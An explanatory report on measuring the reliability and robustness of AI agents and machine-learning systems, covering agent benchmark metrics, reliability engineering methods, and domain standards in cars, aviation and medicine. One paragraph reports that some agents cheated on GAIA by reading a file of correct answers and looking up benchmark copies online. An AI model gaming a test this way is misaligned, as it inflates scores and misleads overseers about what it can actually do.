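If accuracy falls from 60% to 54% when users reword their requests, prompt robustness is 54/60, or 0.9. A fall from 10% to 9% gives the same score, so the ratio is useful only alongside the accuracy.

For predictability, the agent finishes a task and then rates its confidence from 0 to 100%. Calibration is good if, for example, the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks that it rated at 80%. Discrimination is an AUROC that measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The Brier score combines the two. With c for the stated confidence and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

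1 − average of (c − y)².

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score of 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79 looks respectable, but the airline can't tell which refunds to check because the agent reports the same confidence for all of them.

The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of the violations),

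where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is an average too. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm on one task in 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations on four tasks in 100. A requirement would need a separate limit on severe violations.

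### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that take several steps of web browsing, file handling and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service with a database and company policies. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

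Each agent attempted every task five times. The team switched off random word choice where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on the servers. The team then changed the conditions in three ways. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. A program renamed data fields and changed date formats, and another made tool calls fail with probability 0.2.

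Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability's narrower range is partly a result of the formulas. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that answered 25.7% of questions correctly has a reliability of 0.82, the same as another that answered 76.2% correctly, because the first agent is usually wrong but fairly consistent. It is therefore hard to say how much reliability "lags" accuracy, since a gain of 0.05 on one scale has no fixed equivalent on the other.

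The separate dimensions are more informative:

- Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse at telling which answers were wrong.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. A judge model did this grading, with the risk of error that judges bring.

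Results for one model can differ widely between benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, so a buyer can't treat consistency as a fixed property of the model.

Tool faults hardly affected the agents. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 had a fault robustness of 0.95 or more, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. Their published pseudocode suggests that the test was mild. When a fault occurs, the software around the agent retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore receives a failed call with probability

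0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about one call in 50, and if it tries again the call will almost certainly work. An airline whose booking system goes down for an hour would learn little from these scores.

Agents were less robust to reworded prompts. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, while most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench. The team attributes the difference to the tasks, since a customer-service request allows only a few sensible actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can start a completely different web search. This is plausible, but some of the loss may come from the rewordings themselves. Although the team told GPT-4o to keep all the original information, the only filter it describes removed formatting and very short texts. If a rewording dropped a detail, any resulting failure still counted against the agent.

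The team also discovered that agents could cheat on GAIA. Agents could access a file containing the correct answers, and some looked up copies of the benchmark on the web. An answer that is looked up is right every time, so such leaks inflate consistency as well as accuracy. The team blocked the routes it found before publishing its final results.

### Results for newer models

The tracker covers models only up to spring 2026. Among them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Later tests use other measures and still show large differences between how often agents succeed once and how often they succeed repeatedly.

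*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program then checked the database for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs but completed only 47.5% of tasks on all 20 runs. For Kimi-K3, a Chinese open model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for more than three-quarters of the tasks.

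Success on every run is closer to the classical idea of reliability than the consistency score, because it is the chance of handling a stated number of demands without a failure. An agent that always fails therefore scores 0. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ, so an agent with a 99% chance of success per run has an 82% chance of succeeding on 20 runs in a row.

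*ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins, includes still newer models but ran each of its 18 tasks only twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 27.8% of tasks, or 38.9% in an easier version with guidance, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33.3% in each version. Two other models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, differed little between runs only because they scored near zero on both, which makes them practical examples of the always-failing agent in the consistency formula.

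Not all of this variation is the agent's fault. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three possible sources: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. If a passenger asks for "an earlier flight", three flights qualify, and the agent picks a different one each time, the problem is that the request didn't specify which flight to choose.

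### Does capability make the metrics redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy ensures reliability only at the limit of perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. At that limit, a sufficiently capable agent would always succeed, so it would be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. Their argument responds to the reasonable objection that developers should work on accuracy and let reliability follow.

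If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little. At 80% accuracy, consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. Predictability also depends on accuracy, although the team describes its measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that always reports its true success rate gets a Brier score of 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%. The objection therefore holds for very accurate agents, but not for most of the agents in the experiment.

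*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined agents close to that limit. The agents had to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data, and the best solved 97% to 100% of 39 tasks. The researchers ran five OpenAI models another five times each. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, as the objection predicts. However, the agents succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. An airline could not have used those ratings to decide which cases a person should review. The sample is small, and with so few failures it is hard to measure how well the agents can tell the two apart.

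Another objection is that consistency can be worth less than it seems. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, while another always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest. Their long-run consistency scores are 0.36 and 1. If a user asks each question five times and keeps the majority answer, the first agent is right at least 94% of the time and the second is still right only 80% of the time, so the less consistent agent is better. But this works only when a user can compare answers before acting on them, which the airline can't do with refunds its agent has already issued. For such actions, an agent that always fails on the same cases is preferable, provided engineers can identify those cases and send them to a person.

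Rabanser and colleagues accept that how much each dimension matters depends on the use. They want identical results from an agent in a software build process and varied ones from a brainstorming tool.

### Weights and missing pass marks

That flexibility makes the overall score hard to defend, because the score weights its three dimensions equally for every use. The team calls its choices subjective and advises people to look at the individual measures. On GAIA, doubling the weight on robustness would reverse the order of the top two agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts most of the same measures but does not combine them. It recommends that testers set a minimum for each measure before running any tests.

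Separate minimums remove the arbitrary weights, but someone still has to justify the minimums, as the plant's risk assessment did for the pressure valve. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum consistency and safety before deploying an agent, and that the requirements rise with its autonomy. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but is unacceptable when it works on its own, though they don't derive figures for either case.

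Calculating an AI agent's failure rate in use would require an operational profile, which describes the inputs it will meet and how often. Rabanser and colleagues say that agents have no such profile, since they may meet any web page, tool or instruction. They add that nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, and that an agent's surroundings keep changing. Their scores instead weight all the tasks in a benchmark equally. Their experiment also left out deliberate attacks, so an agent with excellent robustness scores might still be vulnerable to prompt injection. They present their measures as a first step, for use until the field can define operational profiles and failures.

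The claim about operational profiles is too pessimistic for an agent with a narrow job. An airline, for example, has years of records of customer requests and can restrict the agent to a few tools. It could weight test tasks by how common each type of request is and set a limit on wrong refunds based on their cost. The claim is much harder to dispute for a general assistant with access to the whole web.

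### Failure analysis before testing

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) start with the missing definitions rather than the scores. They consider a reliability claim valid only if it states what counts as a failure, the operating envelope (their term for the operating conditions, which here include the agent's tools) and the evidence.

Their definition of failure includes unacceptable ways of reaching a good result. A refund to the right passenger is a failure if the agent skipped the identity check. They also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. This criterion is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning that a model writes out may be a justification after the fact, so a tester can't be sure from it how the model reached its answer.

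To find out what can go wrong, they adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list each way that a system can fail, with its causes, its warning signs and the controls against it. They sort failures into four levels. At level 1 a component fails, such as the model or a tool. At level 2 the agent's working loop fails, for example because it trusts an outdated memory or retries without end. At level 3 the agent acts outside its authority. Level 4 covers failures in networks of agents and in the organisation that oversees them. These are three of their entries, shortened:

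| Failure | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | 1–2 | Reliance on surface cues, fragile prompts | Large change after rewording or a tool fault | Checks on data formats, a safe fallback |
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Vague procedures, excess permissions, mistaken target | Attempts to delete data or use other accounts | Minimal permissions, confirmation by a person, rollback |
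| Lost information | 4 | Agents summarise for one another | Missing facts after a handover | Fewer handovers, original text passed along |

The analysis directs testers towards failures that a benchmark average would miss. Engineers normally rate each entry in an FMEA for severity and likelihood so that they know which to fix first, but Pan and colleagues give no such ratings. Likelihoods would have to come from records of agents in use.

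### Counting failures against exposure

Those records need a measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity the system had to fail. For an agent this could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues show why it matters with data from self-driving cars, whose makers had to report "disengagements", the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, to the state of California. The figures cover December 2017 to November 2019:

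| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Zoox had seven times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo, although Waymo had nearly four times as many in total. Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's about 98,000.

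To estimate the trends, the engineers modelled the expected number of events in month t as

exp(α + βt) × miles driven that month,

where α sets a company's starting rate and β its trend. A negative β means improvement. The usual version of this model assumes that monthly counts scatter only as much as independent random events would. Waymo's scattered about twice as much, measured by variance. After a correction for this, its apparent 2% monthly improvement could easily be chance, while those of Cruise and Pony AI remained. The engineers conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress.

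Even the corrected rates are a poor guide to which cars were safest, because a disengagement is not a crash and the count misses dangerous moments when nobody took over. Companies may also have tested on different routes. The case does show that the method works when someone keeps the records, but nobody has published comparable records for agents. Pan and colleagues note that registries of AI incidents record failures but not how many tasks succeeded, which makes a failure rate impossible to calculate. None of their three cases involves a tool-using agent, so the part of their programme on agents remains untested in the field.

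### Evidence that expires

Unlike a steel valve, an AI agent may change after it is tested, because its developer can replace the model, edit its instructions or connect a new tool at any time. Pan and colleagues therefore tie evidence to the exact configuration that produced it. When a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the operator should record the change and retest the affected parts, because the old evidence may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues treat each change as a repair and compare the failure rate before and after it to see whether the system improved. If an agent modifies itself, each update it keeps also counts as a repair, and a person should confirm the important ones.

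This rule is sound but requires a lot of testing. Supporting a claim that an agent fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 independent test tasks without a failure, and an airline that changed its agent every week would have to repeat them every week. Testing only the affected parts takes less work and is reasonable when a developer adds a tool that only some tasks use, but a new model can change the agent's behaviour on any task.

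With a closed model, the operator may not even know that something has changed. *GardenBench* (2026) sends a model the same prompts at the same time each day, for less than $50 a run, and compares the answers. If the answers suddenly changed, the airline would know that its evidence may be out of date, but it would still have to run the full test to find the new failure rate.

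## Robustness requirements written for one domain

An airline that gives its AI agent one narrow job can list the requests the agent will receive and rate how serious each kind of mistake would be. Engineers can do much the same for a network that processes images, once they know what it will be used for. Regulators and standards for road vehicles, aviation and medicine push developers to do this, but each field leaves different parts of the requirement unspecified.

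### Road vehicles

A carmaker might restrict a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself, to motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres an hour. This limits what testers have to cover, but it also means the car has to detect when it has left its domain, for example if it starts to snow during a drive, and do something safe.

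ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. It rates each hazard by how often drivers are exposed to it, how severe the harm could be and how easily the driver could regain control. The rating determines how strictly engineers must develop and test the function. In workshops held for *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), Swedish automotive experts confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. For example, it requires engineers to review source code and to run tests that exercise every part of a program, but engineers learn little from reading a network's millions of weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) adds that a single test is enough to exercise every neuron.

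ISO 26262 also deals only with malfunctions. A sign reader can misread a faded sign even when every part works as designed, because the design isn't good enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a sign, that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them yet. If they know that a scenario is hazardous, they improve the system or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain. They look for unknown hazards through simulation and road tests until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which they must set and justify themselves.

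ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same approach to the AI components of a vehicle. Developers have to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, build an argument that the model meets them, and keep checking that it does after the cars are sold. Neither document sets a maximum error rate for a pedestrian detector or specifies how much fog it must work in.

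### Human vision as the threshold

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose a way to decide how large a change a network must withstand. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They call the resulting requirements reliability requirements, but these concern robustness because they specify no period of use or failure rate.

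The team started with the same catalogue of computer-vision hazards that the DENSO researchers cited, and kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image could represent. Of 50 image transformations in common software, 45 matched one of these hazards, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. The experiment used eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, grainy noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

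The strength setting of a transformation is a poor measure of its effect. Brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while the same setting on a bright photograph makes it harder. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visual change, Δᵥ, between an original image and its altered version:

Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise Δᵥ = 1 − VIF.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an automatic estimate of how much of the original image's visual information survives. It equals 1 when nothing is lost. In one example, a brightened picture of a car had a visual change of 0.507, and a blurred one had a visual change of 0.985.

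About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment in which they saw each image for 200 milliseconds and said whether it contained a car. For each transformation, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images from ImageNet. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The team sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. They also set a second threshold at the point where people's answers stopped matching those for the originals. The team repeated the experiment with four of the transformations on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

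| Change | ImageNet: accuracy drops | ImageNet: answers change | CIFAR-10: accuracy drops | CIFAR-10: answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

The thresholds lead to two requirements:

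- Correctness-preservation: on images altered up to the accuracy threshold, the network must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: on images altered up to the other threshold, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the images have barely changed.

Only correctness-preservation needs labelled images.

None of the 13 networks the team tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet, but by 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10.

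The ImageNet failures are due more to the test than to the networks. To pass, a network has to show no loss of accuracy even after the tester adds 1.645 standard deviations to the measured loss as a safety margin. ResNet-50, a widely used network, identified cars correctly in 99.53% of original images and 99.08% of noisy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so it would have needed to score about 100.5% on the noisy images to pass. Testing more images at a time would shrink the margin, but a network that lost no accuracy would still fail 95% of the time. The rule for people was easier, because their range ends only where their loss becomes statistically significant. Allowing a small stated loss, such as half a percentage point, would make the requirement possible to meet.

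Hu and colleagues also report that prediction-preservation exposed weaknesses that accuracy missed, but their evidence is doubtful. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by 4.8 points under JPEG compression, so at least 4.8% of its answers must have changed, yet the paper reports only 2.3%. If two neighbouring rows of the results were swapped by mistake, that would explain most of the discrepancy, but correcting them would also remove the paper's main example.

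Both requirements compare a network's results on altered images with its results on the originals. In the paper's illustration, ResNet-50 recognises one in three original images and one in three brightened images, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. Neither requirement sets a minimum accuracy, so a carmaker would have to add one.

The method still improves on a pixel budget such as 8/255 because it gives a reason for the limit. A requirement that accuracy not fall under frost with a visual change of up to 0.84 describes something that happens on roads, and a program can check it. But each requirement covers only one kind of change, and the tests sample every strength equally, although light frost may be far more common than heavy frost. The thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the limit drops from 0.84 to 0.61 between the two collections, so a carmaker that changes its camera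 may have to repeat the experiment. That would take fairly little viewing time, since 5,000 glances of 200 milliseconds add up to less than 17 minutes for each kind of change.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance isn't binding, but it sets out what the agency expects to see before it approves a system. Its central idea is learning assurance. Engineers can't trace written requirements to a network's weights as they do to ordinary code, so the applicant has to build confidence through the data, the training process and tests of the result.

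The applicant first describes the operating conditions at two levels. For a camera that helps pilots land, the conditions for the whole system include altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. Those for the network add properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast. The applicant then has to:

- show that the data cover these conditions, and test the network on every pair of them;
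- put a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on data it has not seen;
- verify that ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't upset the output anywhere in the domain;
- test adverse cases, including snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial examples;
- choose measures of robustness and state acceptable levels for them.

EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant. It considers formal verification promising for the adverse cases but notes that current methods work only near individual inputs.

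The agency's main worked example is a landing system from the company Daedalean. A camera on the nose of a small aircraft films the approach to a hard-surfaced runway in daylight and good visibility. A network finds the four corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and shows the pilot how far it has strayed from the correct path. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes a joint project in which the FAA flight-tested the system, partly to find out whether it could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails.

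Here a failure is an error whose size can be measured. The requirements limit the distribution of errors over a sequence of images, which suits a camera that photographs the same runway many times during one approach. The developers kept whole runways out of the training data so that the system could not score well on the test by having seen the same runways before. A separate group prepared the test images, and nobody labelled them until the test phase.

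Other parts of the case are less complete. EASA acknowledges that the project didn't write down the complete system requirements, which would be central to a real approval. The evidence on robustness consists of maps showing which parts of an image influenced the network and an analysis of how the network's errors affect the calculated position. EASA presents its cases as illustrations and doesn't expect them to meet every objective, but this one omits the step that is hardest for a deep network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) still describes one part of the required evidence, showing what a network's internal representation of the scene contains, as an open technical problem.

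A narrow domain makes robustness requirements easier to write. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines a domain for the same task. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the approach path of exactly one runway, and the weather must be clear daylight. Six numerical ranges define the approach path. Anyone can check whether a test image belongs to this domain, largely because it excludes fog, darkness and obstructed views. Pilots can accept those exclusions because they can look out of the window and land without the system. A carmaker, however, can't exclude every pedestrian partly hidden by a parked van.

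### The aviation standard and its status

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It adds a cycle of data preparation, training and verification to the existing steps for developing avionics. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's slides from that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

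Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to levels where a failure would have little or no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version of the standard will cover only levels C and D. EASA also won't accept machine learning at levels A or B at first. But it assumes that its own example, the landing system, could contribute to a "hazardous" failure, one step below catastrophic, which normally calls for level B. The system may therefore be too critical for the first approvals.

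Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe the FAA's objection that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error and how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. It has been working through individual applications, including an early one for a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA made no concessions for the network being one part of a larger system.

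Formal European rules are also unfinished. EASA made its first proposal in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA also proposed a third issue of its guidance, which extends to systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

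### Medicine

The tuberculosis and kidney-cancer networks described earlier were research projects. A company that wants to sell such a network must specify which patients and equipment it is for. A well-documented example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and, without a doctor interpreting the images, gives clinic staff a recommendation either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

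The authorisation covered one camera model and adults with diabetes not yet diagnosed with this kind of damage. The trial, published by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues in 2018, enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites, of whom 819 had fully analysable results. A result counted as a failure if it disagreed with that of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images of the same eyes. The targets, set in advance, were to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and to clear at least 82.5% of those without it.

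The device detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate may not be above 85%. Even the measured rate means missing about one in eight patients with the disease. That would be unacceptable for a brake, but it is easier to defend for a screening test, since many of these patients would otherwise have no eye examination and the clinic tests them again a year later. The researchers also measured how often the device could give an answer, and it did so for 96.1% of patients. This figure matters because a strict quality check on the photographs could raise the other two scores by rejecting difficult eyes.

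If the manufacturer wants to support a second camera, the old trial no longer covers the whole product. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol that states how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers agree on certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for an AI device describes each intended change, the data and tests that will check it, and its likely benefits and risks. For the second camera, the manufacturer would specify the test images and the pass mark before adapting the network. If the updated network passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

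The FDA relies mostly on reporting to address differences between patients and hospitals. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers give separate results for patient groups, clinical sites and types of equipment, and plan how they will monitor performance after the sale. The guidance sets no limit on how far accuracy may fall from one hospital to the next. The manufacturer proposes a limit, and the FDA's reviewers decide whether it is acceptable for that device. The European Commission's draft guidance on which AI products count as high-risk also covers medical devices, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

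The three cases divide the work differently:

| | Recognising cars | Finding a runway | Screening eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | A wrong or changed answer | Too large an error over a sequence of images | Missed disease or a needless referral |
| Conditions | One kind of image change at a time, up to the human threshold | Hard runways, daylight, good visibility | Stated patients and one camera |
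| Tolerance | No loss of accuracy | Derived from the safety assessment | 85% detected, 82.5% cleared |
| Evidence | Random samples of altered images | Unseen runways and flight tests | A trial at ten sites |
| Left to the developer | Minimum accuracy, combined changes, failure rate | Acceptable levels of robustness | Pass marks, subject to the FDA's review |

Knowing the domain makes it fairly clear which failure a robustness requirement should address and under what conditions. How much failure to tolerate is still a judgement, but a regulator who knows how the system will be used can at least question it.

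### Whether people are the right standard

Human performance can be too low a threshold, although it replaces an arbitrary number with a measurement. The participants in the car experiment had 200 milliseconds, whereas a driver watches the road continuously. With more time, they might well have recognised cars through heavier frost. People also drive badly in the dark, and a buyer may reasonably expect a car with radar to do better. The eye trial avoided this problem by comparing the device with a specialist centre instead of the staff of an ordinary clinic.

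Hu and colleagues consider the opposite worry, that the human standard is too hard for networks to meet. They argue that a fair comparison should still use that standard, and that training on the full range of changes might enable networks to meet it, though they haven't tested this.

The human threshold also doesn't address attacks. An image altered to fool a network can have a visual change of zero, well inside the human range. But the test draws frost and blur at random, and PRBench showed that a network can withstand nearly all random changes and still fail under every attack. Human performance is therefore best used as a minimum for natural changes, with a separate requirement for attacks.

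### Conditions missing from the list

Hu and colleagues begin their paper with crashes in which Tesla cars failed to recognise emergency vehicles. But none of their eight transformations represents a fire engine parked across a motorway lane. Such a scene is difficult because it is rare, even if the image is clear.

EASA requires tests on every pair of conditions, but these could also miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and an unusual approach angle coincide. Its landing case lists eight conditions. If engineers divide each into five ranges, they have to cover 700 pairs of ranges, which is feasible, but covering every combination of all eight would take 390,625 cases.

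ISO 21448 requires developers to search for unknown hazards, but a search that finds none has the same statistical limit as any other test without failures. Driving a million kilometres without meeting a new hazard shows only that such hazards probably occur less than about three times per million kilometres on similar roads.

The other reply is to detect unfamiliar conditions during use instead of listing them all beforehand. A monitor can compare each image with the domain and warn the pilot when it doesn't fit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a monitor that examines the network's internal values to catch images that meet the written conditions but that the network can't handle. Monitors make errors too, so a requirement needs limits on missed warnings and false alarms. The system also needs a safe response to a warning. A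 pilot can take over and a clinic can refer the patient, but a car in fast traffic has only seconds to respond.

### Domains that change

A domain can change while its written description stays the same. Camera lenses get dirty, airports repaint their runways, and a clinic's patients grow older. EASA therefore suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect these changes after deployment.

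How well anyone can do this depends on whether the correct answer becomes known later. The landing system's developers can compare its output with satellite navigation and the airport's radio guidance when these are available, and a large disagreement shows that an image is worth recording. An eye clinic learns much less, because specialists see only the patients the device refers. They can identify its false alarms, but patients it wrongly clears go home, and nobody may notice the error for a year. To measure missed cases sooner, the clinic would have to send some cleared patients to a specialist as well.

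A developer can plan for a deliberate change of domain. EASA's guidance treats use at a new airport as a change of installation. The applicant may reuse much of the old evidence but has to collect data for the new conditions and repeat the stability and robustness tests. This takes more work than declaring a network robust once and for all, but it is needed because the original requirements covered only the stated conditions.

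### Models without a single domain

A general-purpose language model may draft a letter for one user and explain a medicine to the next, so its developer can't define a domain for it as Daedalean did for a landing camera. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant who builds a ready-made model into an aviation system has to identify and deactivate the functions the system doesn't need. This may be possible for a vision model with separate outputs for aircraft and birds. But a developer can't simply turn off a language model's knowledge of poetry, and the research on unlearning shows that removing a whole subject is hard.

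A robustness requirement written for one domain can apply to the product instead of the model. An airline whose AI agent is restricted to refunds and rebookings only needs to know how well it handles those tasks. This works if the restrictions hold, so the requirement also has to cover attempts to get around them, including prompt injection.

A company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses can't foresee every use, and a weakness in the model may appear in all of their products at once. Narrow requirements for particular harms, like Anthropic's for biological and chemical weapons, address part of this problem. General requirements would have to address the rest, which fits the proposal by Tamponi and colleagues to keep general standards and add domain-specific ones beneath them.

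## International and European robustness standards

General robustness requirements for AI come mostly from two groups of committees. ISO and the IEC write voluntary standards for worldwide use. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards that can serve as evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Neither group has yet published a standard that specifies how robust a network must be.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

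The international series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, consists of an overview (2021), a standard on formal methods (2023) and a draft on statistical methods (2025).

| Part | Status | What the user must do | Changes to withstand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Overview | Technical report | Nothing, since it only gives background | Examples | None |
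| 2: Formal methods | International standard | Define a property mathematically and check it over a stated domain | User's choice | User's choice |
| 3: Statistical methods | Draft | Document the domain, changes, metrics and thresholds, then test and monitor | User's choice, with reasons | User's choice, with reasons, before the test |

Part 1 describes a workflow in which developers state robustness goals, plan and run tests, interpret the results and decide whether the network is robust. It says that goals must be well defined. Its example of a poorly defined goal is that a network be robust to inputs unlike those it was trained on, which is unclear because the network might handle some such inputs and fail completely on others. The improved version only limits the inputs to the same domain and adds a reference to a list of metrics. It doesn't specify how large an error is acceptable, so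 two testers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

If a network fails, the workflow sends developers back to an earlier step, where they may modify the metrics. This makes sense in research, where the metric may be the problem. In a compliance test, it would let a company change the metric after seeing the result.

Part 2 has three steps. The user describes the network mathematically, states a requirement in the same terms, and runs a verifier. The standard covers four properties:

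- Stability: the output stays the same under a given change.
- Sensitivity: the output moves only within a given limit.
- Relevance: the inputs that most influence the output are acceptable ones.
- Reachability: a system that the network steers can, or can't, enter a given set of states.

The user has to decide which changes and limits matter. Part 2 says that formal methods can have trouble with scale but describes them as applicable to all types of neural networks. This is optimistic, because the best tools in the 2026 verification competition left many image tasks unsettled.

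### What the draft on statistical methods requires

Part 3 is the most demanding for its users. In June 2026, ISO/IEC's page showed that voting on it had closed, but it was still a draft.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. Under Part 3, the company would first describe the program's domain, such as applications in German for office jobs. It would then list the changes the program should withstand, such as typing errors and unusual layouts, state how strong they may be, and justify the list. It would have to set a threshold for each test in advance, which closes the loophole in Part 1, and test meaningful combinations of changes, such as typing errors in an unusual layout. After the sale, it would regularly collect new applications and repeat the assessment, more often if the risk is high.

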